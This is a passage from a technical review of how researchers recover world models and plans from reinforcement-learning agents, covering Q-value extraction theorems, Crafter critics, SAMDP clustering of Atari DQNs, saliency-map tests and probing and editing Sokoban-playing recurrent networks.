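In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The dynamics models recovered from the two agents differed from each other by an error of 0.00017, some 42 times smaller than their error of about 0.007 relative to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. The shared error could also come from the extraction method. Both extractions used the same network design, which predicts the next state as a change from the current one, and a bias in the method would push both models the same way.

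### Reading choices instead of values

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, had already proved a related theorem that uses only the agent's choices. Their environment is finite and fully observed, its dynamics stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is deterministic and accepts instructions made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. On every instruction, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each transition probability P to within

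$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and instructions of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

The proof uses instructions that make the agent bet on one of two outcomes. Suppose a lever opens a door with unknown probability. The agent is told to pull it 100 times and see the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. If the probability is 0.3, its choice switches when k is near 30, so we can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the choice switches.

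Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some instructions, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer instructions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes. It also covers agents that randomise their actions, provided δ is below one half, so these agents cannot avoid encoding the dynamics by randomising.

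The two approaches differ in how much they tell us about the dynamics when an agent optimizes only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The choices show only which action has the highest Q-value. We can fully recover the transition probabilities from the Q-values themselves if γ = 0 and each goal gives a reward of 1 for arriving in a particular state, because Q(s, a, g) is then the probability that action a leads from s to g.

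None of these proofs covers a DQN that is trained on one Atari game, takes a few recent frames as input, and learns values for a single score. Researchers claimed in 2016 that DQNs learn an internal model of their games, but the evidence for that claim has to come from observing the networks themselves.

### A value function in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for knowledge of an environment's dynamics in an agent with a single reward function. They trained a PPO agent for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 with each unit of health. They then edited one feature of an observation at a time, such as an item in the inventory, and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed.

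A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of 3,483 states, the critic valued the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe above those missing one or both, compared with 25% expected from a random ranking. The same held for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.67% of states, and the critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.31%. In 82.25% of cases, nearby water added the most value when the agent's health and internal water level were both low, and the corresponding figure for food was 83.24%.

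The critic also used the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. Replacing an early inventory with a late one from the same episode lowered the value of both early and late scenes in 89.1% of episodes. The agent has no memory, so the items it carries are its best clue to which achievements it has already earned. This clue can outweigh other information. The critic typically gave a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, although the agent needs the pickaxe to mine the stone. The lower value may be partly justified, because an agent without a pickaxe can usually still earn the point for making one.

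The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. Lava carried no penalty, whereas starvation reduced the reward by 0.1 for each unit of health lost, and food, water or energy was almost always low just before the agent entered the lava. The agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes, so dying early could lose it further reward. Retraining with a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour and raised success on the two hardest achievements. The low value estimates could still have been accurate for the original policy, since a critic predicts the reward its own agent will collect, which may be far less than a better agent would collect.

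Naderi and colleagues describe these results as evidence of an implicit world model. The edits rule out a critic that merely associates diamonds with reward. But the diamond, iron and plant tests all used states immediately before a successful collection, and a critic could pass them by learning that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe is worth about one point. It would not need to represent what happens next, such as the diamond disappearing from the map and entering the inventory. Many dynamics are consistent with the values for a single reward function. The main results also come from a single training run.

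### From a recoverable model to a model in use

An agent with an explicit model can perform well even if that model is inaccurate. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three systems that learn to predict their own future internal states. In CartPole, where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it, the system TD-MPC2 solved the task from images. However, its predictions ten steps ahead explained only 29.6% of the variation in the internal states that followed, compared with 97.4% when it received the true physical state. By contrast, another system, LeWM, explained 96.7% of the variation at ten steps from images but scored only 151, compared with 757 from the true state.

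These results need not conflict with the close link between return and model accuracy in Reacher, because that link concerned a model recovered from Q-values, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a separate prediction component. They suggest that the policy and value networks might hold predictive information that makes up for the component's errors. Their experiments show that high reward does not guarantee an accurate explicit model, but they used only three simple, deterministic tasks and so provide little evidence of how often agents earn high reward with an inaccurate one.

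An agent's values can contain enough information to recover a model of the environment even if the agent never uses one. For example, an agent in the 60-step corridor could act from a table of accurate Q-values for reaching each cell. The table determines the dynamics completely, and P-learning could extract them. But the agent chooses an action by looking up its current cell and goal and comparing the values of left and right, without predicting where either step would take it. If the effects of the two actions were swapped, an agent that planned with a model could correct the model and replan at once, whereas this agent would have to relearn its values.

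In the Reacher experiment, too, the researchers supplied the methods that turned values into predictions and predictions into plans. The agent's network had no input for a target velocity, so the success on velocity goals came from the Q-values, the extraction method and an added planner working together. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes the presence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Failure to recover a model from a policy also does little to prove that the agent lacks one, because an agent might predict well and plan badly.

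A researcher can combine the recovered dynamics with the policy to calculate how long the agent is likely to stay in each group of states and where it is likely to go next, without assuming that it has any options. But the dynamics describe single steps, so they cannot show whether the agent treats a longer course of action as a unit.

Evidence that an agent uses information about its environment's dynamics has to come from the computation that produces its actions, as in intervention studies of Sokoban-playing networks. Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to prove that a world model exists may be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an intervention amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model.

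## Observing Atari agents through saliency and activation maps

Zahavy and colleagues at the Technion looked for temporal abstractions in the activations of trained DQNs and claimed that the networks develop them unaided. They presented a manual analysis at ICML in June 2016. Two follow-up papers automated the search that year, and a longer version from 2017 combines the results. The group described these abstractions as an internal model of the game and argued that they explain the success of deep reinforcement learning.

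### Mapping the activations

The researchers trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded 120,000 states from each agent's play. For every state they saved the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer, which feed directly into its Q-values. They also saved the Q-values, the action and the reward, and extracted features of the game from the screen, such as the ball's position in Breakout.

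To draw the states on a flat map, they compressed the 512 numbers in two stages. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced them to 50, and t-SNE reduced the 50 to two coordinates. t-SNE first converts each point's distances to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours, scaled so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, set this number to 30. t-SNE then moves the points on the map until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. States with similar activations should therefore end up close together.

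The researchers coloured the map by one feature at a time, looked at the game screen each point represented, and drew arrows between successive states. They labelled a group of clusters an option if it had clear entry and exit regions.

### What the maps showed in three games

In Breakout, three neighbouring clusters held the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The ball was heading for the tunnel in one cluster, on the right of the screen in another, and bouncing back from the bricks in the third. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it had finished the tunnel. Every path to the clusters with an open tunnel ran through one small region of the map. The value estimates rose as bricks in the tunnel disappeared, and peaked when it opened. Zahavy and colleagues identified the three clusters as an option that ends when the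 tunnel is complete.

In Breakout, an emulator bug sometimes lets the ball through before the tunnel is open. The states where this happens formed another cluster, with values as high as those of the other tunnel states. The researchers took this as a sign that the network represents the game's dynamics and not only its pixels.

In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus, surfacing with one to five only refills the oxygen, and surfacing with none loses a life. The map separated states by oxygen level and number of divers on board. After picking up a diver, the agent moved into a set of clusters where it kept shooting until its oxygen ran low, then surfaced. It could enter these clusters from two regions, depending on its oxygen level, but reached the refuelling states through only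 one, so the researchers identified a refuelling option.

The agent had not learned this option perfectly, since it sometimes surfaced with plenty of oxygen left. It also never collected more than two divers or explored the bottom of the screen, and having a diver on board did not raise its value estimates. Without a diver, it hovered just below the surface and kept shooting as its oxygen fell. DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, which shrinks the bonus for rescuing six divers and partly explains this behavior.

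In Pacman, the agent eats bricks in a maze while two ghosts chase it. The clusters differed in which bricks remained and where the agent was. The agent collected the four bonus bricks at specific times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. The researchers concluded that it had learned a policy based on location, much like the solution to a maze.

### Turning clusters into skills

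Interpreting the maps by hand was slow, and Baram and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier claim to have observed skills (their word for options) lacked quantitative evidence. They replaced the manual reading with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), a small model that describes an agent's play as moves between groups of states. Building one takes five steps:

1. **Features.** Each state becomes three numbers: its two map coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, all rescaled to have the same mean and variance.
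2. **Clusters.** A version of K-means, described below, sorts the states into groups.
3. **Skills.** Every move from one cluster to another counts as a skill, which starts in the first cluster and stops on arrival in the second.
4. **Durations, rewards and transitions.** The program averages how long the agent stays in cluster *i* before leaving for cluster *j* and the discounted reward it collects on the way. It also counts how often each departure from *i* leads to *j*. It ignores visits shorter than two steps and drops transitions with a probability below 0.1.
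5. **Selection.** The researchers build many such models and choose one using four criteria.

Ordinary K-means assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The SAMDP version also considers neighbouring time steps. It assigns the state at time *t* to the centre μ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu \rVert^2$$

Here x_j holds the features of the state at step *j*, and *w* is the number of steps considered on each side. Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10 and three successive states have the values 0, 6 and 0. Ordinary K-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10, which is nearer. With *w* = 1, the sum of squared distances is 36 for the centre at 0 and 216 for the centre at 10, so the state joins its neighbours at 0. This is equivalent to replacing each state with the average over its window, here 2, and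 then finding the nearest centre. The rule smooths the agent's path before clustering it, and this smoothing by itself lengthens the stays in each cluster.

The model also assigns a value to each cluster. The value of cluster *i* is the reward collected there plus the discounted value of whichever cluster comes next:

$$V_i = r_i + \sum_j \gamma^{k_{ij}} P_{ij} V_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - P_\gamma)^{-1} r$$

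P_ij is the probability that a departure from *i* leads to *j*, k_ij is the average number of steps before that departure, and P_γ is the table of discounted probabilities γ^{k_ij}P_ij. The Technion papers, including *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), have a plus sign in place of the minus. This is apparently a misprint, because it would make future rewards lower a state's value. If digging earns 5 points over 60 steps and always leads to a final stretch worth 20, then at γ = 0.99 the digging cluster is worth 5 + 0.547 × 20, or about 15.9. With the plus sign, its value would be about −5.9.

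The four selection criteria are:

- **Value error:** the difference between the SAMDP's values and the DQN's average value estimates for the same clusters, relative to the size of the latter.
- **Inertia:** how widely the states in each cluster spread around its centre.
- **Intensity factor:** the ratio of moves between clusters to moves within them. A low ratio means long stays.
- **Entropy:** how unpredictable the next cluster is, weighted by cluster size. It is zero if each cluster has only one exit.

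Ben Zrihem and colleagues tried between 15 and 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7 steps on each side. They ranked the models by each of four criteria and worked down the rankings together until one model had appeared in all four. In the selected models, most clusters led to only a few others. In Breakout, one cluster corresponded to carving the left tunnel and had one main exit, but other clusters had many exits and no clear skill.

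The group took sparse transitions as evidence that the clusters are well located in time, but the method makes sparse transitions more likely. The window smooths out brief visits, the program deletes rare transitions, and two of the four criteria favour long stays and few exits. The definition of a skill is also so broad that any agent that visits more than one cluster has skills, even if it moves at random. Baram and colleagues note that their skills depend entirely on the clustering and inherit its artefacts, and that the model reveals little about how the agent acts within a skill.

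### The eject button

The researchers also tested whether they could use a SAMDP to detect that an agent was about to do badly, so that a person or another program could take over. They built a model from 100 episodes, then estimated two sets of transition probabilities, one from the highest-scoring episodes and one from the lowest-scoring. In 60 new episodes, they matched each state to its nearest cluster and tracked which set of probabilities better explained the agent's moves. When the low-scoring set became more likely, the program ended the agent's run.

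| Game | Average score, all episodes | Average score, episodes not ejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

The differences that Baram and colleagues call performance gains come from leaving the ejected episodes, which nobody took over, out of the second average. If half the Breakout episodes had scored 400 and the other half 186, the average would have been 293, and discarding the worse half would have raised it to 400 without improving any episode's score.

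The test shows that moves between clusters help predict poor episodes, since discarding episodes at random would not tend to raise the average. But a warning counts fully even if it comes just before the agent loses its last life, when a replacement player could do little. A simpler rule, based on the current score and the number of lives left, might have worked as well. Clusters could also predict failure in an agent without options, because an agent that chose every action separately would still visit some parts of the game more often in its bad episodes.

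### Other explanations for the clusters

The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map can be much larger than the gaps in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE produces the same map if the same amount is added to every squared distance. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to about 31.64 and 31.76, yet the map still shows two well-separated clusters. If the data is first reduced with PCA, the maps are no longer identical, but in the paper's tests, datasets with very different degrees of clustering still gave similar maps.

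The maps still have some value despite these results. Adding a constant preserves the order of each point's neighbours, and earlier work has proved that well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map. But a clear gap on the map between "digging" and "tunnel open" does not show that the network separates these situations sharply. The SAMDP has the same problem because it clusters the map coordinates rather than the activations. The researchers also tried using the activations without t-SNE, but preferred the map because it was fast and gave "nice results".

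Successive states are also similar regardless of what the network has learned, because two successive DQN inputs share three of their four frames. Almost any method that groups similar inputs will therefore keep the agent in one group for many steps.

The statistical test did not rule out this explanation. None of the 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than the selected SAMDP. However, if each state is assigned at random to one of 20 clusters, the agent changes cluster on 95% of its steps and stays in each for an average of only 1.05 steps. Any grouping based on visual similarity should easily score better than these random models.

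The group's papers do not report two controls that would have been more informative. One is to apply the same procedure to the raw pixels of the recorded frames. The other is to feed those frames through an untrained network with the same design and cluster its activations. If either produced the same digging and refuelling clusters, the clusters would reflect the game and the agent's route through it rather than anything the network had learned to represent.

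The game's rules could also explain the single exit from the digging clusters. Broken bricks are not replaced until the next wall or game, so the agent cannot return to the earlier states once the tunnel opens. Any map that distinguishes a closed tunnel from an open one will show a one-way passage when the tunnel's last brick breaks. In Pacman, the number of bricks can also only decrease, so clusters based on that number must follow one another in order.

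The emulator-bug cluster is better evidence that the network groups states by more than visual similarity, because its states had the high values typical of an open tunnel while the tunnel was still incomplete. But a DQN has to separate states with different Q-values anyway, so the cluster could reflect expected reward rather than a stretch of behaviour.

The group's own grid-world example shows that whether clustering recovers an agent's skills depends on the representation. An agent walks to a ball and returns along an overlapping route. Clustering its positions mixes the outward and return trips. When the researchers mirrored the coordinates of the return trip, the two routes separated and the clusters matched the agent's skills. They argue that a DQN can learn such a representation by itself. In Atari, however, the screen often already shows the difference, for example through a missing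 column of bricks or a diver on board.

ICML published the 2016 paper's three reviews and the rebuttal. One reviewer found the results convincing but called the analysis "largely a manual process" and noted that related states could end up in several clusters. Another saw little technical content and wanted the researchers to test their suggestions for improving DQNs. No reviewer asked for a comparison with raw pixels or an untrained network. In their rebuttal, the researchers conceded that their analysis was manual and specific to each problem, but maintained that a DQN finds temporal abstractions automatically.

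### Saliency maps

An activation map shows which states a network treats as similar, while a saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a chosen output, such as a value estimate. The simplest saliency method computes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps have used Atari games.

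Zahavy and colleagues used saliency maps, computed from derivatives, to study why DQNs did badly on Breakout's second wall. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best networks at the time scored around 450. The second wall looks the same as the first apart from the score on the screen. The maps showed that the score's pixels affected the DQN's value estimates, so the researchers suspected that the agent had tied its play to particular scores and could not transfer what it knew to the second wall. They suggested training an agent that could not see the score. Another possible cause, seen in their activation maps, is that when few bricks remained, the agent often got stuck in a loop in which the ball bounced around without hitting any.

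Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a different method because they found derivative maps hard to interpret. They blur a small patch of the current frame and measure how much the network's output changes. For the policy, the saliency of a patch is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where I is the original input, I′ is the input with the blurred patch, and π_u is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores for "left" and "right" from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.4 and 1.2, the saliency is ½(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.2. Repeating this across the screen gives a complete map.

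The method was tested on agents trained to imitate an expert. Some agents saw "hint pixels" on the screen that revealed the expert's action, while control agents saw random hints. The two groups played too similarly to tell apart, but the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

The maps are harder to interpret for a DQN, because its outputs combine how good the situation is with how good each action is. If hiding an object lowers the Q-values for "left" and "right" from 5 and 4 to 3 and 2, the object is highly salient even though the agent's choice stays the same. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, therefore argue that tests of saliency methods should account for this ambiguity.

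Greydanus and colleagues found that the critic of their Breakout agent suddenly began responding to the far left of the wall and kept doing so for about 70 frames. They had expected possible tunnel locations to be salient from early in the game. They called the behavior a "tunneling mode" and reported that the agent could switch into or out of it in a single frame. Their agent was recurrent, so it could have stored such a mode in its memory. But a half-dug tunnel stays visible, so an agent without memory could respond in the same way.

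They also ran a preliminary test of the agent's memory by shrinking its stored numbers by 1% and measuring the effect on the policy. The effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. As they point out, any disturbance might matter most at that moment, so the result does not show that the memory holds a plan or a mode.

### Testing saliency by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps and tested some of the explanations. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers, two of them from Zahavy and colleagues. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that the Seaquest agent shoots at a diver because it has "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

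A saliency method alters pixels, often producing screens that cannot occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score, then generated new screens from the altered game state. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stay salient when it is moved. They tested agents without memory that they had trained with a method related to A3C.

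In Breakout, they shifted the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not only its presence. This is evidence against a general concept of "tunnel", but an agent could still have learned to dig in one particular place, as in the option for digging on the left that Zahavy and colleagues described. The test also measured saliency, not whether the agent kept aiming at the moved tunnel.

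The next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The changes in reward and saliency had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.27 for the method that masks whole objects. The experiment supports Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion that agents can rely on the score, at least in this game. It also shows that saliency poorly predicts how much a change in the score will affect play.

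Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression, formed from watching a few clips, that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 recorded frames, distance and saliency were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied between enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but cannot establish an explanation by themselves.

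Even an accurate saliency map explains only one output at one moment, whereas an option spans many decisions. If the left side of the Breakout wall is salient on 70 successive frames, the agent might be following one decision to dig or making 70 separate decisions that happen to agree. Atrey and colleagues' survey includes an example of the second interpretation, in which researchers speculated that their agent "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". To tell these apart, one must change the agent's internal state while keeping the screen the same, as in the intervention studies of Sokoban-playing networks.

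### Explaining whole trajectories

Later methods cover longer stretches of behaviour. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses saliency maps, but to systematically compare agents trained with different reward functions, learning algorithms and environment dynamics rather than to inspect a few frames. It also uses behavioural experiments to check how the agents' patterns of attention relate to what they do.

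Other methods select or compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. *TREX* (2026), which explains agents that pursue several objectives, describes two earlier approaches. The first, HIGHLIGHTS, finds important states in an agent's play and shows a short clip around each. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) also uses importance to analyse trajectories. The second approach removes selected trajectories from the training data, trains smaller policies on the rest, and attributes any changes in behaviour to the missing data. This can show which training data a behaviour came from, but not whether the trained network represents that behaviour as a unit.

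Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, return to the Technion group's question. They argue that Atari games with fixed scenes cannot show whether a network groups states by meaning or by similar pixels, so they used Procgen, whose games generate new levels with varied scenery. They also avoided t-SNE at the clustering stage, because its maps of their agent changed drastically when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed. Instead, they gave a PPO agent a small additional network that learns a stable two-dimensional map during training and assigns each state to one of eight clusters.

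In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges to reach a mushroom, the clusters divided episodes into recognisable stretches, such as preparing to jump to a higher ledge or approaching the mushroom. They also exposed a mistake. The "approaching the mushroom" cluster depended on the wall at the right edge of the level, not on the mushroom. In one episode where the wall was visible but the mushroom was not, the agent stayed in that cluster while walking back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

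The varied levels make it less likely that the clusters reflect only similar pixels, although successive frames within a level still look alike, which helps keep them in the same cluster. Zhang and colleagues also trained the clustering together with the agent, and the agent received its cluster number as an extra input to its decisions. The added training objective made the clusters tighter, whereas an ordinary PPO agent's activations formed no clear clusters on a t-SNE map. The study therefore shows that an agent can work with such a grouping with little loss of performance, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary agents develop one unaided.

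*Divergent Paths* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, whose steps consist of text, to predict whether an attempt will succeed. It converts actions and observations into vectors and clusters them separately for each task, so that an attempt becomes a path through a graph, much as in a SAMDP. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters and leaves out steps that fit none of them. On a medical benchmark, the method also excludes the last step of every attempt because the final diagnosis would reveal the outcome. A similar precaution in the eject-button test would have shown whether the warnings came early enough to be useful. The clusters in *Divergent Paths* are based on what an agent sees and does, so they need not correspond to anything the model computes.

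*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) divides single runs of trained robot policies into segments. These policies take images and language instructions as input, and many of them produce a chunk of future actions from each input. A statistical method might find a change in behaviour halfway through a chunk, but researchers cannot alter the input for the rest of the chunk alone, because the policy has already produced those actions. *IMPACT-VLA* therefore places segment boundaries only where the policy receives new input, so that researchers can intervene on one segment at a time. Designers set the chunking, as they set action repeat in Atari, so the chunks are not themselves evidence of learned temporal abstraction.

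## Testing for plans inside Sokoban-playing networks

Researchers have looked for plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. A plan here is an internal representation of future actions or their effects that forms before those actions happen and that the agent uses to choose what to do. Besides observing the agents, they have changed a network's internal state without changing the screen.

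### A game with fatal mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner that is not a target can never be moved again, so the level becomes unsolvable, though play continues. A push that earns a reward can also make the level unsolvable, for example if a box on the nearest target blocks the only corridor to the others. An agent that always takes the quickest reward will fail such levels.

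Sokoban also avoids two problems of the Atari studies. First, the whole board is visible and every move has a predictable result, so an agent needs no memory to know its situation. Second, the board does not show where the boxes will go next, whereas a half-dug tunnel in Breakout shows where to aim. DeepMind's researchers generated 900,000 standard training levels, with four boxes in an 8 × 8 playing area, and kept other levels for testing, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising routes. They also made a "medium" set from levels that an earlier trained agent had failed ten times in a row.

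### A memory shaped like the board

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this work examines. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and outputs. A ConvLSTM arranges its memory as a grid matching the board. Each layer of the DRC has 32 of these grids, called channels, and so stores 32 numbers for every square. It updates every square using the same small blocks of weights, called kernels, each covering only that square and its eight neighbours.

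The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before every move. This gives nine layers of sequential computation per move, and the network's memory carries over to the next move. Information spreads one square per layer, except through a shortcut that sends averages and maximum values to the whole board. A small final network turns the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

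DRC agents are model-free, so they have no component trained to predict the next state. They learn from the reward alone, using an actor-critic method. An agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gains 10 for finishing the level and receives a small penalty for every step.

### Gains from time to compute

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of standard test levels, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without memory and 84% for an agent with an explicit model of the game. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) solved 3.5% fewer levels, while a version with one layer and one tick solved 18.5% fewer.

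A large enough set of rules of thumb might produce the same scores, so testing the effect of extra thinking time gives more specific evidence of planning. The researchers made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing on the unchanged board. This raised the DRC's success on medium levels by about 5% but did not improve an ordinary LSTM, whose memory has no spatial layout.

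Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and studied how extra thinking time improved its performance. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the rate fell slightly below its peak. On levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions.

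The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, seemingly to gain time for planning. This lowered its score and made no progress on the level. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a cycle with standing still for the same number of steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained agents with a lower penalty for standing still than for moving. The lower that penalty was, the more often standing still replaced walking, while the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same.

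These results rule out a fixed rule that maps each board to an action, since extra time before acting would not change such a rule's output. They do not show what the network computes during that time. Its memory is blank at the start of each level, so some of the benefit might come from filling it with any useful description of the board, not necessarily a plan.

### Reading the route and changing it

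In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC(3,3) agent. To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers tested the agent in three stages.

In the first stage, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the episode ended.

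The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe could score high accuracy by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, and averaged it over the five answers. Probes applied to the network's memory did far better than probes applied to the raw board. A probe given only the 32 numbers for the square in question did almost as well as one also given the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares. The network therefore stores the answer for a square at that square's place in its memory. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own network, using hard levels and all three layers at once. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions, and the box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead.

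In the second stage, Bush and colleagues examined how the answers changed while the network computed. Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route blocked by a wall and then shifted to a longer one. In others, the arrows switched which of two boxes went to which target. The researchers also made the agent wait for five steps in 1,000 episodes and read the arrows after each of the 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows matched the agent's later behaviour more and more closely.

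In the third stage, the researchers edited the memory. A linear probe scores an answer by multiplying the 32 numbers g at a square by 32 weights w and adding up the results. To make the network represent that answer, they added the weights to the numbers:

$$g' = g + w$$

This raises the probe's score for the answer by ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, which the agent normally solved the short way. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for one direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken that step or made that push. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

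| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates varied widely between sets of random weights. Some sets redirected the agent often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route makes that route less attractive. The trained weights still did much better, especially in the third layer. The 200 levels of each type were 25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

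The agent had to complete most of the long route without further directions. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed to trace that route. But the short route was marked "never" throughout, so the test does not show that the agent would have kept to the long one by itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, changing single steps in ordinary hard levels. Editing the box directions produced the chosen push in 49.3% of cases. The agent often did not make pushes that would have trapped a box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Editing the agent directions had much less effect, with rates of 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. Bush and colleagues' rate of 98.8% was probably higher because their levels gave the agent a free choice between two walking routes,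 whereas in an ordinary level much of the agent's path follows from where it has to push the boxes.

Bush and colleagues also followed their network through its first 50 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the probes worked and how many more medium levels the agent solved with five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, which fits the view that extra thinking time helps by improving the plan, although many abilities improve together during training.

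### Search from both ends

The growth of the arrows reminded Bush and colleagues of bidirectional search, in which a program works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. This can greatly reduce the number of sequences to examine. If every step offers three choices, a forward search 12 steps deep has 3¹², or 531,441, possible sequences. Two six-step searches have 2 × 3⁶, or 1,458, in total.

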